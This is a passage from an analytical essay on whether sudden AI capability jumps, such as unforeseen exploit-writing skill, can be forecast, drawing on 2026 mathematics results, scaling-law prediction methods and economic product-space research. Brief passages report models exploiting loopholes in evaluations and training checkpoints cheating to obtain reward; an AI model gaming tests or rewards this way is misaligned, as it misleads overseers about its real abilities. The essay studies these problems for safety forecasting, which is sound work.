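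AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a different objection, that evolution does not appear to have been optimising for the things humans are good at. Human flight, for example, was not a sudden success after millions of years of selection for airspeed. AI developers do train for the skills they want, so they should see those skills improve along the way. This objection is strong for bug fixing but weak for exploit-writing, because the company isn't training for exploits, just as evolution wasn't selecting for flight to the moon.

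Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how autonomous AI systems will be and how closely people will supervise them. These assumptions matter for monitoring because a developer can save and test checkpoints of a model that learns only in training runs, but a model that keeps learning while it works may become more capable after the last scheduled test.

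Soares acknowledges that people who doubt the sharp left turn now are likely to go on doubting it until too late, because most of the advance evidence Soares expects is already available. Some things could change the prediction, including a technical understanding of intelligence and the passing of certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn, but Soares can't say in advance which thresholds those would be, which leaves a regulator little to act on. Both the visible-growth view and Soares's view predict a run of good test results, so such a run gives little help in choosing between them.

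### The 2026 results in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest recent case of AI results changing much faster than almost anyone expected. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked the leading models for being unable to multiply numbers consistently. Within a few months in 2026, AIs, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

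Only a year earlier, in July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, when mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began trying them out. It also notes that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so success on them might not carry over to research.

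The number of solved problems clearly jumped, but it is harder to say whether the models' underlying skill did, because the number also depends on how many problems people give them. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000, so the model solved or advanced roughly 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of everything it tried. A model with the same skill, given 40 problems, would have fully solved two or three, and the public would have heard about only those few proofs.

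A low success rate is good enough in mathematics because failed attempts cost little. OpenAI supplied complete proofs for 42% of the 372 problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. A mathematician who can discard bad proofs automatically is in the top row of the table above, where 9% reliability is enough to break even. Once models passed a level like this, it made sense to try thousands of problems, and the number of solutions then rose far faster than the success rate.

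The few controlled tests look more like rapid, regular improvement than a sudden leap. First Proof, a project that sets AI systems unpublished research problems, has run several batches. Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems in the second batch got a passing grade across four systems. In the third, according to First Proof (2026), an academic team's system called ProofCouncil solved nine of ten and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven, in each case two more than in the previous batch. Two extra problems out of ten is a small difference, and the batches contain different problems, so these results can't rule out a jump, but no jump is needed to explain the record.

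In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026, based on their interest and difficulty, and gave five AIs $300 of computing per problem. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom call the usual announcements of AI proofs "a numerator without a denominator", because companies publish the successes and not the failures. They note that nobody knows when models first became capable of proving the results announced so far. To find out, someone would have had to give the same open problems to a series of earlier models under the same conditions.

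So the record supports the threshold argument better than it supports a claim about a jump in skill. Its support for the generalization argument is less direct. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique, which replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object borrowed from another field. The technique appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", as one would hope to see from general problem-solving. But the companies want their models to be good at mathematics, so this skill didn't grow unnoticed beside the ones they were training.

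Discovery hasn't sped up everywhere, either. The survey of discovery records, published in August, found a sharp acceleration in reports of software vulnerabilities but no clear acceleration in the seven series it tracked on algorithmic efficiency. If a general ability had switched on, one might expect a more even effect. The survey suggests that the gap could be due to differences in spending, difficulty, secrecy and data, or to different thresholds in different fields.

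### Setting the threshold in advance

Someone who accepts the threshold argument might reply that thresholds can be predicted. If a company knows that an undetected failure costs four times as much as a success is worth, it can calculate the 80% threshold today and set an alarm at 70%, so the later rush to delegate wouldn't be hidden.

*How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* measures progress by the length of task an AI can complete. It takes a working year as the dangerous length, about 1,000 times the level at the time of writing. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so with one doubling every six months, the threshold was about five years away. To get there in six months, the length would have to double every two or three weeks. This calculation is useful because it gives developers a number to watch, the doubling time. If that fell to one month, the threshold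 would be ten months away instead of five years, and the developer would know after a doubling or two.

The reply works when someone knows which level of reliability matters, has a test that measures it, and can keep running the test until the model reaches that level. Exploit-writing may not meet any of these conditions. The company might set its alarm at 80% because customers would pay for automated security work at that level, but 9% is already enough for an attacker who can easily retry. Each use of a capability has its own threshold, and the developer may know very little about the people whose thresholds are lowest.

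Thresholds also move without any change in the model. Suppose the company that gains 1 from a success and loses 4 from an undetected failure adopts a checking tool that catches half the failures at no cost. At 75% reliability, the value per task becomes 0.75 − 4 × 0.125 = 0.25, the same as it would be with an 85% reliable model without the tool. A monitor that tracks the model's scores would record no change.

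AI can reach even a precise and public threshold, such as an Olympiad gold medal, long before people expect it. If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book that Soares co-wrote, reports in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* that superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025. Outside forecasters had less information than the laboratories, which could test their own models. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry while evaluating an unreleased model. The evaluation let OpenAI learn of the ability before the public did, but only after the model had acquired it.

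Tests can also be too easy to show a model's limits. METR couldn't put an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do, and a developer can't count the doublings left before a threshold if it doesn't know how capable the model is now.

None of this helps with the ability the generalization argument is about. The bug-fixing company can choose a safe level for exploit-writing only if it has thought of exploit-writing, and a general problem-solver may be good at things nobody there has thought of. The company could test a wide sample of unrelated tasks to see whether the model is becoming more general, but it could not learn from a rising average which dangerous skill to look for.

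## The case that jumps can be foreseen by watching their ingredients

On the precursor view, a skill can appear suddenly in task scores even though its ingredients have been growing steadily. The bug-fixing company might see its model fail every exploit-writing test until the month it passes most of them. But if writing an exploit depends on, say, tracing how data moves through a program and predicting how the program will handle bad input, the company could have measured those skills while the exploit score was still zero. It is hard to choose the right ingredients in advance and to turn the measurements into a forecast.

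### Reading a jump from a smooth curve

A 2022 post on a forum for AI safety researchers suggested an easily measured ingredient, the log-probability that a model gives to the right answer. On seven BIG-Bench tasks, this had risen smoothly even though scores turned sharply upward at a certain model size. The author hoped to track worrying behaviour, such as seeking power, in the same way, by checking whether its probability rises from one model size to the next. After criticism in the comments, the author claimed only to predict whether a behaviour would eventually appear, not when.

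For some tasks, a forecaster can predict when a jump will happen. Take the 30-token answers from earlier, and suppose each new model is half as likely as the last to get a token wrong. The first two models have error rates of 20% and 10%, so they get 0.1% and 4% of whole answers right, and both look like failures. A forecaster who has noticed the halving can predict error rates of 5% and 2.5% for the next two models, which give scores of 21% and 47%. This forecast requires knowing how the test defines success, how long the answers are and how quickly the errors are falling.

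Critics in the same discussion asked where on a smooth line the jump would come, and whether tasks that never improved had equally smooth lines. If they did, a smooth rise would be useless as a warning. The 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues gives some reason for concern. On multiple-choice questions, the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers rose together and separated only slightly above 10²² operations. Anyone watching only the right answers would have mistaken a general change in the models' probabilities for progress on the task. Another commenter imagined estimating the chance that a chimpanzee would invent algebra. The estimate would be practically zero, even though humans, who are close relatives of chimpanzees, invented it.

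According to one remark in the discussion, which sums up the precursor view well, people surprised by a capability will probably conclude afterwards that they hadn't known what to measure. This is likely true, but easy to say with hindsight. Better evidence would come from predicting a skill using only models that lack it or barely have it, which two groups tried in 2024.

### Fine-tuning a weak model to foresee a later skill

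Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, observed that a model too weak to do a task from a few examples in its prompt can often do it after fine-tuning, or further training, on that task. With more fine-tuning data, the skill appears in even weaker models. If this shift follows a regular pattern, researchers can use it to predict the point at which the skill will appear without fine-tuning.

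They measured how advanced a model is by its pretraining loss, L, and assumed that the score on a task stays flat until the loss falls to some value E and then rises in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing and A is the steepness of the rise. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They fitted A, B, k, α and C to the results of many fine-tuning runs. Then they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model without fine-tuning will acquire the skill.

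Suppose, using invented numbers, that the skill appears at a loss of 2.0 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 1.9 after 1,000 and at 1.8 after 100. Each tenfold cut in data lowers the required loss by 0.1, so with only the ten examples in a prompt, the skill should appear at 1.7. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.78 can observe the first three points and predict the fourth, even though that model still scores at chance when only prompted.

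Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve using only checkpoints of the smallest model and checked it against the two larger ones. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the most advanced of the smallest model's checkpoints to see how early a prediction could succeed. The last column of the table converts their results into time by assuming that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months, an estimate cited in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025).

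| Benchmark | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute | Equivalent time at that rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 19 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 18 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 11 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 8 months |

Eight to nineteen months would be a very useful warning, but the conversion from compute to months is generous, because better data or training methods can make a skill appear sooner without extra compute. A developer who uses ten times as much compute for each new model could also skip past the point where a skill appears, if that point is at eight times the previous model's compute. In principle, the developer could deal with this by fine-tuning checkpoints during the larger run, since a checkpoint a quarter of the way through has used only a quarter of the compute.

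The margin of 0.1 is also less strict than it sounds, as their most ambitious forecast shows. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models on APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16% of problems when prompted. They predicted that the skill would appear once the loss had fallen by about another 0.15, which they estimated would take a model of 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, a difference of 0.15 in loss corresponds to a more than fourfold difference in model size. Most of their errors on the four benchmarks, however, were well below 0.1. The forecast assumed a larger model trained on the same data, so results from later models trained on different data can't confirm it.

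Even so, this is the most direct answer to the problem Wei and colleagues raised, because it makes predictions from models that score no better than chance. Forecasts reach much further for skills that models have already begun to show. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted one such skill across a thousandfold increase in compute.

The bug-fixing company could use the method by collecting a few hundred working exploits and fine-tuning copies of its model on them. Those copies would be better at writing exploits, so the company would have to guard them carefully. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills, which hacking generally requires. They don't know why the method works, either. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that has yet to happen in the model, or it might bring out an ability that is already there. In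 the second case, the company would have detected an existing capability that ordinary prompts failed to elicit, rather than forecast a new one.

### Predicting hard tasks from easy ones

The other 2024 method uses scores on easy tests as the ingredients. It comes from the analysis that Google DeepMind's safety plan cites, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, then looked for a few weighted combinations of scores that accounted for most of the differences between models. One combination, close to an average of all eight scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation. A second, which emphasised mathematics and code, and a third, mostly about programming, brought the total to about 97%.

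They then fitted an S-shaped curve from these factors to the score on a harder task:

score on the harder task = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three factors, the other letters are fitted constants, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Some model families gained more ability than others from the same training compute, so using the factors instead of compute lets a forecaster put all the families on one curve. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the laws are called "observational" because the factors come from observed benchmark scores.

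To test the curves, Ruan and colleagues fitted them to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and predicted the scores of the other 30. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The factors predicted the rise on these tasks much better than training compute did, even though in some cases the models used for fitting were only slightly better than chance. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from much weaker models. Programming ability was an especially important ingredient in those predictions. They published the fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the predictions remained accurate.

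That advance commitment makes the result much more convincing than a curve someone draws after a jump. But as Pimpale and colleagues note, the method can predict a new family's results only after someone has tested models from that family on the easier benchmarks. It uses scores on cheap benchmarks to estimate scores on expensive ones, and it can't predict what next year's model will score on either. It could still save the bug-fixing company a lot of testing, because agent tasks are slow and expensive to run. *PACE* (2026) similarly looks for cheap questions that can stand in for agent tests.

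Pimpale and colleagues added the missing step by predicting a model's general ability from its release date, and then its benchmark score from that ability. They tried six forecasting methods on past data from 38 models. Predicting scores through general ability gave a typical error of about 8 percentage points for the leading models, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date. They had few leading models to test on, so the difference is less certain than it looks.

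In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used a similar method to forecast scores for January 2026, measuring general ability by people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, they predicted 54% for agents with simple tools and 87% for agents that testers had worked hard to improve. They saw a similar gap at the time, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple setup and 62% with the best public one. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, their two forecasts were closer, at 55% and 66%. They thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into improving hacking agents. If so, even the 66% forecast reflected only modest effort, and was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

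They also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they ignored the new practice of letting models compute for longer before answering.

### What has held up since 2024

The reasoning models that followed from that practice were a hard test of predictions based on ingredients. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and elsewhere, shows how such predictions can work well and how they can also fail. The researchers wanted to estimate models' ability on hard questions using only questions that had become too easy. They gave a language model pairs of transcripts in which two AIs had solved the same easy problem, and asked it to judge which AI showed more ability. They calibrated these judgements on models from one half-year, then used them to estimate the ability of models from the next.

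For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the judgements cut the average squared error by a factor of 5.3 compared with scores alone. They worked best in coding and cybersecurity, where much of the information was in the models' written reasoning and, for cybersecurity, also in how they used tools. Two models can therefore both have perfect scores while one is visibly closer to solving harder problems. But the factor of 5.3 overstates the method's advantage, because the comparison forecast assumed that every new model would only match the average of the previous six months. A forecast that assumed the usual rate of progress would probably have been more accurate.

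When the researchers went back to early 2025, the method badly underestimated the first reasoning models' ability in mathematics. The average squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary ones. Hiding the written reasoning from the judge removed only about half of the error. In the main tests, the error had not grown when a new model was much stronger than the older ones used for calibration. This suggests that the method works well for stronger models of a familiar kind but poorly for a new kind of model, which is where developers most need the warning.

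Recent work also clarifies when training loss can measure progress, as it does in the fine-tuning method. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that loss follows a predictable curve even in models with as few as 4 million parameters, if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. They saw no curve with four combinations of settings per model size, but an accurate one with 256. Small errors still compounded when they extrapolated. They also rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their pretraining data is the same.

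That condition is awkward for skill expansion, which usually changes the model's training data. Researchers can compare models trained on different data by measuring their loss on a common text, as Snell and colleagues did successfully with two versions of OpenLLaMA. But Lourie and colleagues showed in 2025 that the ranking of two training datasets on a question-answering task reversed depending on whether the common text was web pages or computer code.

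Changes in training can also distort benchmark scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training models on a test's own tasks makes scores look more predictable and mixes in the effect of each model's release date. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could make an ingredient look stronger than it is.

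Other researchers look for ingredients inside the network during a single training run. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports predicting when a skill would appear in six small models, each time to within 25%, even though Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing varies randomly between seeds. Similar methods may also predict unwanted behavior. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), some checkpoints rarely cheated to get their reward but scored high on a precursor of cheating. They later cheated more than checkpoints that had already been cheating often but scored low on the precursor.

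### Skills that nobody has named

Each method can forecast a capability only if someone has already thought of that capability. The company can't collect fine-tuning examples of a skill it hasn't imagined, and it can't fit a curve to a test that doesn't exist. The factor method is also limited by the choice of benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues' three factors account for 97% of the variation in the eight benchmarks they chose, and programming appeared as a factor because one of those benchmarks tested it. If none of the benchmarks tests a skill, differences between models in that skill don't contribute to the variation, however large they are.

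A skill's ingredients can be as hard to identify as the skill itself. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) notes that researchers can typically find measures of hidden progress only after the skill has emerged. They take apart a model that has the skill, find the parts responsible and trace them back through earlier checkpoints. The resulting measures can be used to forecast the same skill in the next model, but they come too late for the first one. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists the automatic discovery of such measures as an open problem, along with forecasting thresholds from small models and internal measurements.

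Developers can forecast behaviour too rare for their tests to catch, if they can specify what they are looking for. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a particular harmful output. The highest probabilities grew predictably as they tried more queries, so they could forecast the risk from up to a thousand times as many. A developer who tests 10,000 queries might estimate the risk over 10 million. The forecast is for wider use of an existing model, though, rather than for a new one.

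Having to name a skill in advance is a limited problem, because people have already named many of the capabilities they fear most, including exploit-writing. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples costs little compared with training a new model, so a company could check a long list of dangerous skills, including some that seem far-fetched. It could also look for tests on which a model does much better than its general ability predicts. Mythos Preview was above the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index in this way, but a result from a finished model comes too late to count as a forecast. For a skill that no one has listed or tested, these methods offer only the general factor, which can't single out a dangerous skill.

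### Where the three views disagree

- Does a map of related tasks predict the next skill? The visible-growth view needs the next skill to be close to the present ones on a map someone can draw in advance. On the hidden-generalization view, the skill that matters may be nowhere near them.
- Does narrow training stay narrow? If practice at fixing bugs improves little besides fixing bugs, the company can test near what it trains. If the practice builds general problem-solving, it has to test far more widely.
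- Do precursors give usable warning? The precursor view needs signals that come early, work on new kinds of model and don't raise too many false alarms.
- Did developers catch real jumps before release? Small experiments can show that a warning is possible, but only an actual release can show whether a company's tests produced one.
- Does a warning lead to action? All three views could be wrong about what matters most if developers see a dangerous capability coming and carry on anyway.

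## Does a map of related activities predict the next one? Evidence from economies

Economists have worked on a similar problem for longer than AI developers have. Countries add new exports a few at a time, trade statistics record the additions, and governments want to know which products their country could make next. For nearly twenty years, researchers have tried to answer that question with a map that places related products close together. The comparison with AI is loose, but the visible-growth view relies on the same kind of map, and the economists' version has long been tested.

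### From trade records to a map

Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues (2007), in *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations*, started from the idea that what a country needs to make one product is often useless for another. Making cotton shirts takes different skills from making chocolate, though not more skill, and an oil pipeline can't carry fruit. Listing everything each product needs would be impractical, so they looked at exports instead, reasoning that if two products need similar skills, equipment and institutions, the same countries should tend to export both.

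They first had to decide what counts as exporting a product, since most countries export a little of many things. They used revealed comparative advantage, or RCA:

RCA = (product's share of the country's exports) / (product's share of world exports)

If coffee makes up 6% of a country's exports and 2% of world exports, the country's RCA in coffee is 3. A country with an RCA above 1 in a product counts as exporting it competitively.

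The proximity of two products is the smaller of two conditional probabilities:

proximity of A and B = min{P(exports A, given B), P(exports B, given A)}

Suppose four countries export A, three export B and two export both. Two of the three B exporters also export A, which gives 2/3, and two of the four A exporters also export B, which gives 1/2. The proximity is the smaller fraction, 1/2. Using the smaller fraction keeps a rare product from seeming closely related to another by coincidence. If the world's only exporter of ostrich meat also exports cars, the share of ostrich exporters that export cars is 1, but the proximity stays low because hardly any car exporters export ostrich meat.

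Density measures how close a new product is to everything a country already exports:

density = (product's total proximity to the country's present exports) / (product's total proximity to all products)

If jackets have a proximity of 0.6 to shirts, 0.3 to shoes and 0.1 to fish, and these are the only other products, a country that exports shirts and fish has a density of 0.7 around jackets.

The resulting network of 775 products is called the product space. Most of it is sparse, with about 65% of proximities below 0.2. Machinery, metal products and chemicals form a dense core, while fishing and tropical farming lie at the edge.

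### How well the map predicts new exports

Hidalgo and colleagues looked at products in which a country had an RCA below 0.5 in 1990 and checked what had happened by 1995. For 79% of products, average density had been higher in the countries that went on to export the product than in those that didn't. A country had about a 15% chance of gaining a new product within five years if its nearest existing export had a proximity of 0.8 to the product, and almost no chance if the proximity was 0.1.

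So countries do tend to move to nearby products, but the 79% is weaker evidence for the map than it looks. *Shooting High or Low* (Pinheiro, Alshamsi and colleagues, 2018) explains why. Sweden exports so many things that its density is high around almost every product, while Angola's is low. If diversified countries also gain more new exports, density will appear to predict those gains even if the map has the products in the wrong places.

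Tacchella, Zaccaria and colleagues (2021), in *Relatedness in the Era of Machine Learning*, tested this by comparing the real map with a scrambled one. They tried to predict which products with an RCA below 0.25 a country would export competitively five years later, using about 5,000 products and 169 countries. The real map did only slightly better than the scrambled one when they ranked all countries' prospects together, but much better when they picked the ten most likely new products for each country separately. The real map therefore does contain information about which products are related.

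But the product space never beat the trivial rule of picking the products a country already exported most relative to the world, even though those amounts were still small. Among the 1,000 most confident predictions, this rule was right more than twice as often as the product space. For the bug-fixing company, the equivalent would be to test exploit-writing directly and look for the first partial successes, instead of inferring the skill from related skills.

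Tacchella and colleagues blame noise in the map, since about 170 countries are too few to reliably estimate how 5,000 products relate to one another. Their decision trees, which use combinations of exports instead of adding up pairs, had 350% higher precision than the product space on the 1,000 most confident predictions. *Product Progression* (2021) also found that tree-based methods beat the trivial rule, and that products with higher scores were more likely to appear. However, Tacchella and colleagues had too little data to hold back a later period, so they trained each model on some countries and tested it on others from the same years. That is an easier test than predicting future exports.

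Nomaler and Verspagen (2022), in *Some New Views on Product Space and Related Diversification*, also found that it is easier to predict which products a country will gain than which countries will gain a product. They tested density and eleven related measures on 155 countries between 2012 and 2018. With all countries and products pooled, every measure predicted gains and losses far better than chance. When they took one product at a time and predicted which countries would gain it, no measure passed a strict statistical test for more than about 30% of products. Small samples explain some of this weakness, because a typical product gained only about five new exporters in six years. A developer predicting what its own model will learn next therefore has an easier version of the problem than a regulator predicting which company's model will first write exploits.

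Losses were common, and they were harder to predict than gains. China gained a comparative advantage in 367 products over the period and lost it in 224.

In the most recent test, *Scarce or Missed Opportunities?*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used exports from 105 countries between 1962 and 2024. Besides density, they measured how many countries with similar exports already made a product, giving more weight to the most similar countries. They listed each country's top 20 prospects on each measure, and on average the two lists shared about half their products.

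The first column of figures below gives the rates at which products became competitive exports within ten years. The other two show the results of applying those rates to an imaginary country that does not yet export 600 of the products competitively.

| Where the product ranked | Rate within ten years | Products in the group | Expected new exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 on both lists | 33.2% | 10 | 3 |
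| Top 20 by similar countries only | 27.8% | 10 | 3 |
| Top 20 by density only | 24.6% | 10 | 2 |
| On neither list | 11.8% | 570 | 67 |

The ranking clearly helps predict new exports, since a product on both lists is almost three times as likely to appear as one on neither. Yet nearly nine in ten of the country's new exports are on neither list, because so many products are on neither. The ranking is therefore useful for picking likely new exports, but inadequate for someone who needs to avoid being surprised.

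Another weakness, which Lee and colleagues point out, is that the likeliest products tend to be simple. When products were ranked by what similar countries make, complex manufactured goods made up 79% of the least promising tenth and only 15% of the most promising tenth. This is partly a result of how the measure works, because simple products are common everywhere. The same tendency would be awkward in a warning system, where the rare and difficult skills are usually the ones that matter.

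The method also can't place a product that no country exports, because both conditional probabilities are calculated from countries that already export it. This problem affects the first country to make a product, though not a country copying its neighbours, and it would also affect the developer of the most capable model.

### Short steps and long leaps

A country that moves only to nearby products can still end up far from where it started. Hidalgo and colleagues simulated countries that repeatedly added every product above a chosen proximity to their current exports. With a minimum proximity of 0.65, Chile could not spread, and South Korea slowly gained a few products near its machinery and electronics. At 0.6, South Korea filled the core of the map after four rounds, while Chile spread very slowly. At 0.55, both countries reached the core. Slightly longer steps let a country that had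 been stuck go almost anywhere, even though each step still looked modest.

Real countries occasionally make larger leaps. Pinheiro and colleagues followed 93 countries from 1965 to 2014. To get around the problem with Sweden, they compared each new export with the other products the same country could have added:

relative density = (density of the new product − average density of the options) / standard deviation of the options' densities

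A value below zero means that the new product was less related to the country's existing exports than its average option. The average value was 0.77, so countries strongly favoured related products, and only 7.2% of observations were below zero. However, each observation averages all of a country's new exports over two years, so several closely related products can hide a distant one. Individual moves into less related products may therefore have been more common than the 7.2% figure implies.

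These moves were most likely in countries at a middle level of development, with an income of about $25,000 per person, and in countries with more education. In the mid-1990s, South Korea moved into products that were more complex and less related to its existing ones than its average option, while Chile had moved into simpler and more closely related products a few years earlier.

Pinheiro and colleagues suggest an explanation. The products most closely related to what a country already makes are mostly simple in poor countries and mostly complex in rich ones, so only countries in between have to enter less related products to move up. South Korea's options changed in this way between 1987 and 2010. By 2010, the products most related to its existing ones were complex, so it no longer had to enter less related ones.

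Countries that made unrelated moves later grew faster, by about half a percentage point a year for each standard deviation of relative density. This is only a correlation, since countries able to attempt such moves may have had better prospects anyway. *The Policy Implications of Economic Complexity* (2022) argues that unrelated moves help only during a narrow part of a country's development. Entering a central product early, while it is still fairly unrelated to what the country makes, can help because it brings many other products within reach, but a country that waits too long misses most of the benefit.

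These findings don't let us predict when a leap will happen. Pinheiro and colleagues ran regressions using a country's complexity, education and capital, which explained less than a quarter of the variation in how related its new exports were. They also counted a product as new only if it stayed above an RCA of 1 for four more years. That is sensible with noisy trade data, but it means nobody could confirm a leap until four years after it happened.

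### Found together or needed first

The proximity between two products is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show whether countries usually learn to make tyres before cars. A forecaster needs to know the order, because tyres can be an early sign of cars only if they come first.

O'Clery, Yıldırım and Hausmann (2018), in *Productive Ecosystems and the Arrow of Development*, built a directed map, the Eco-Space, from products that countries exported before a new one appeared. For each earlier product j and new product i, they calculated

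E = log[P(j was present before i appeared) / P(j was present in any country)]

They illustrate it with an invented world of 100 countries, 20 of which begin to export cars:

| Product | Present beforehand in the 20 future car exporters | Present in all 100 countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Engines | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Milk | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Cattle | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

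Almost all future car exporters produced milk, but so did other countries, so milk doesn't help predict which countries will export cars. Tyres are a good predictor. Engines also have a high ratio, although 16 of the 20 countries started exporting cars without exporting engines first. The map therefore shows which products tend to come first, but not which ones a country needs first. Tyres and cars might also share a third cause, such as a foreign manufacturer moving in.

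Unlike Tacchella and colleagues, O'Clery and colleagues forecast a later period. They built their map, the Eco-Space, from exports between 1984 and 2008, then used it to predict new exports between 2009 and 2015. For a randomly chosen pair of products, one that appeared and one that didn't, the Eco-Space gave the higher score to the one that appeared about 74% of the time, compared with 66% for density on the product space and 50% for guessing. Using both maps together raised the result only from 73.6% to 73.8%. *Productive Ecosystems and the Arrow of Development* measures closeness in the product space by correlations between exports, so the comparison doesn't exactly test the 2007 method.

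The directed map also looks plausible. In it, 72% of products were more complex than the average of the ten products most strongly associated with their arrival. Countries mostly move from simpler products to more complex ones, and some simple products, such as textiles and processed food, lead to many others.

### Why the same theory predicts jumps

The evidence so far tends to support the visible-growth view, because countries usually take short steps and the order of those steps is partly predictable. But economists' explanation for the short steps also implies that new products can arrive suddenly.

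Hausmann and Hidalgo (2011), in *The Network Structure of Economic Output*, set out the idea as a model in which every product needs inputs that a country can't simply import, such as skills, infrastructure or regulations. A shoe factory and a circuit-board factory both need accountants, but only the shoe factory needs people who can tan leather. A country can make a product if and only if it has every input the product needs.

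Products are related because they share inputs, which is why countries move from the products they already make to related ones. A country with 19 of the 20 inputs for a product exports none of it. When it acquires the last input, that product immediately becomes possible, along with any others that lacked only that input.

The model turns this into a formula. Suppose there are N possible inputs, a product needs each one with probability q, and a country has a share r of them. An input gets in the way only if the product needs it and the country lacks it, which happens with probability q(1 − r). The product is within reach if none of the N inputs gets in the way:

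share of products within reach = (1 − q(1 − r))^N

The arithmetic resembles that for the 30-token answer, where every token had to be right. The first column of results below uses round numbers, with 100 inputs and q = 0.2. The other two use values Hausmann and Hidalgo fitted to real trade data.

| Share of inputs held | 100 inputs, q = 0.2 | 80 inputs, q = 0.18 (fitted to 772 products) | 70 inputs, q = 0.30 (fitted to 5,109 products) |
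|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 1.7% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 13% | 23% | 12% |
| 95% | 37% | 49% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the round numbers, going from 50 inputs to 80 gains a country almost nothing. The next ten inputs bring about 12% of all products within reach, and the last ten bring the remaining 87%. (The formula treats each input as a matter of chance. A country that lacks exactly ten inputs can make the products that need none of those ten, which is 0.8^10, or about 11%.)

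Hausmann and Hidalgo call the flat part of the curve the "quiescence trap". A country with few inputs gets no benefit from one more, so it has little reason to add it. They show that the upward curve doesn't depend on the particular probabilities, as long as the inputs countries have are unrelated to the inputs products need.

Whether this counts as a jump depends on what one measures. In the round-number example, each extra input expands the range of products by between a fifth and a quarter, wherever the country is on the curve. On a logarithmic scale, the number of products therefore follows a nearly straight line, which a forecaster could extend. But the forecaster could predict that growth correctly and still be surprised by a particular product, because it doesn't appear until the country has the last input it needs.

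### How much of the model survives

The round numbers in the example are reasonably close to the fitted values. Hausmann and Hidalgo's model fit best with 65 to 80 inputs, of which the average country has 86% to 89% and the average product needs 17% to 30%. In the smaller dataset, these values imply that a typical country can make about 15% of products, and countries actually had a comparative advantage in 13.5%.

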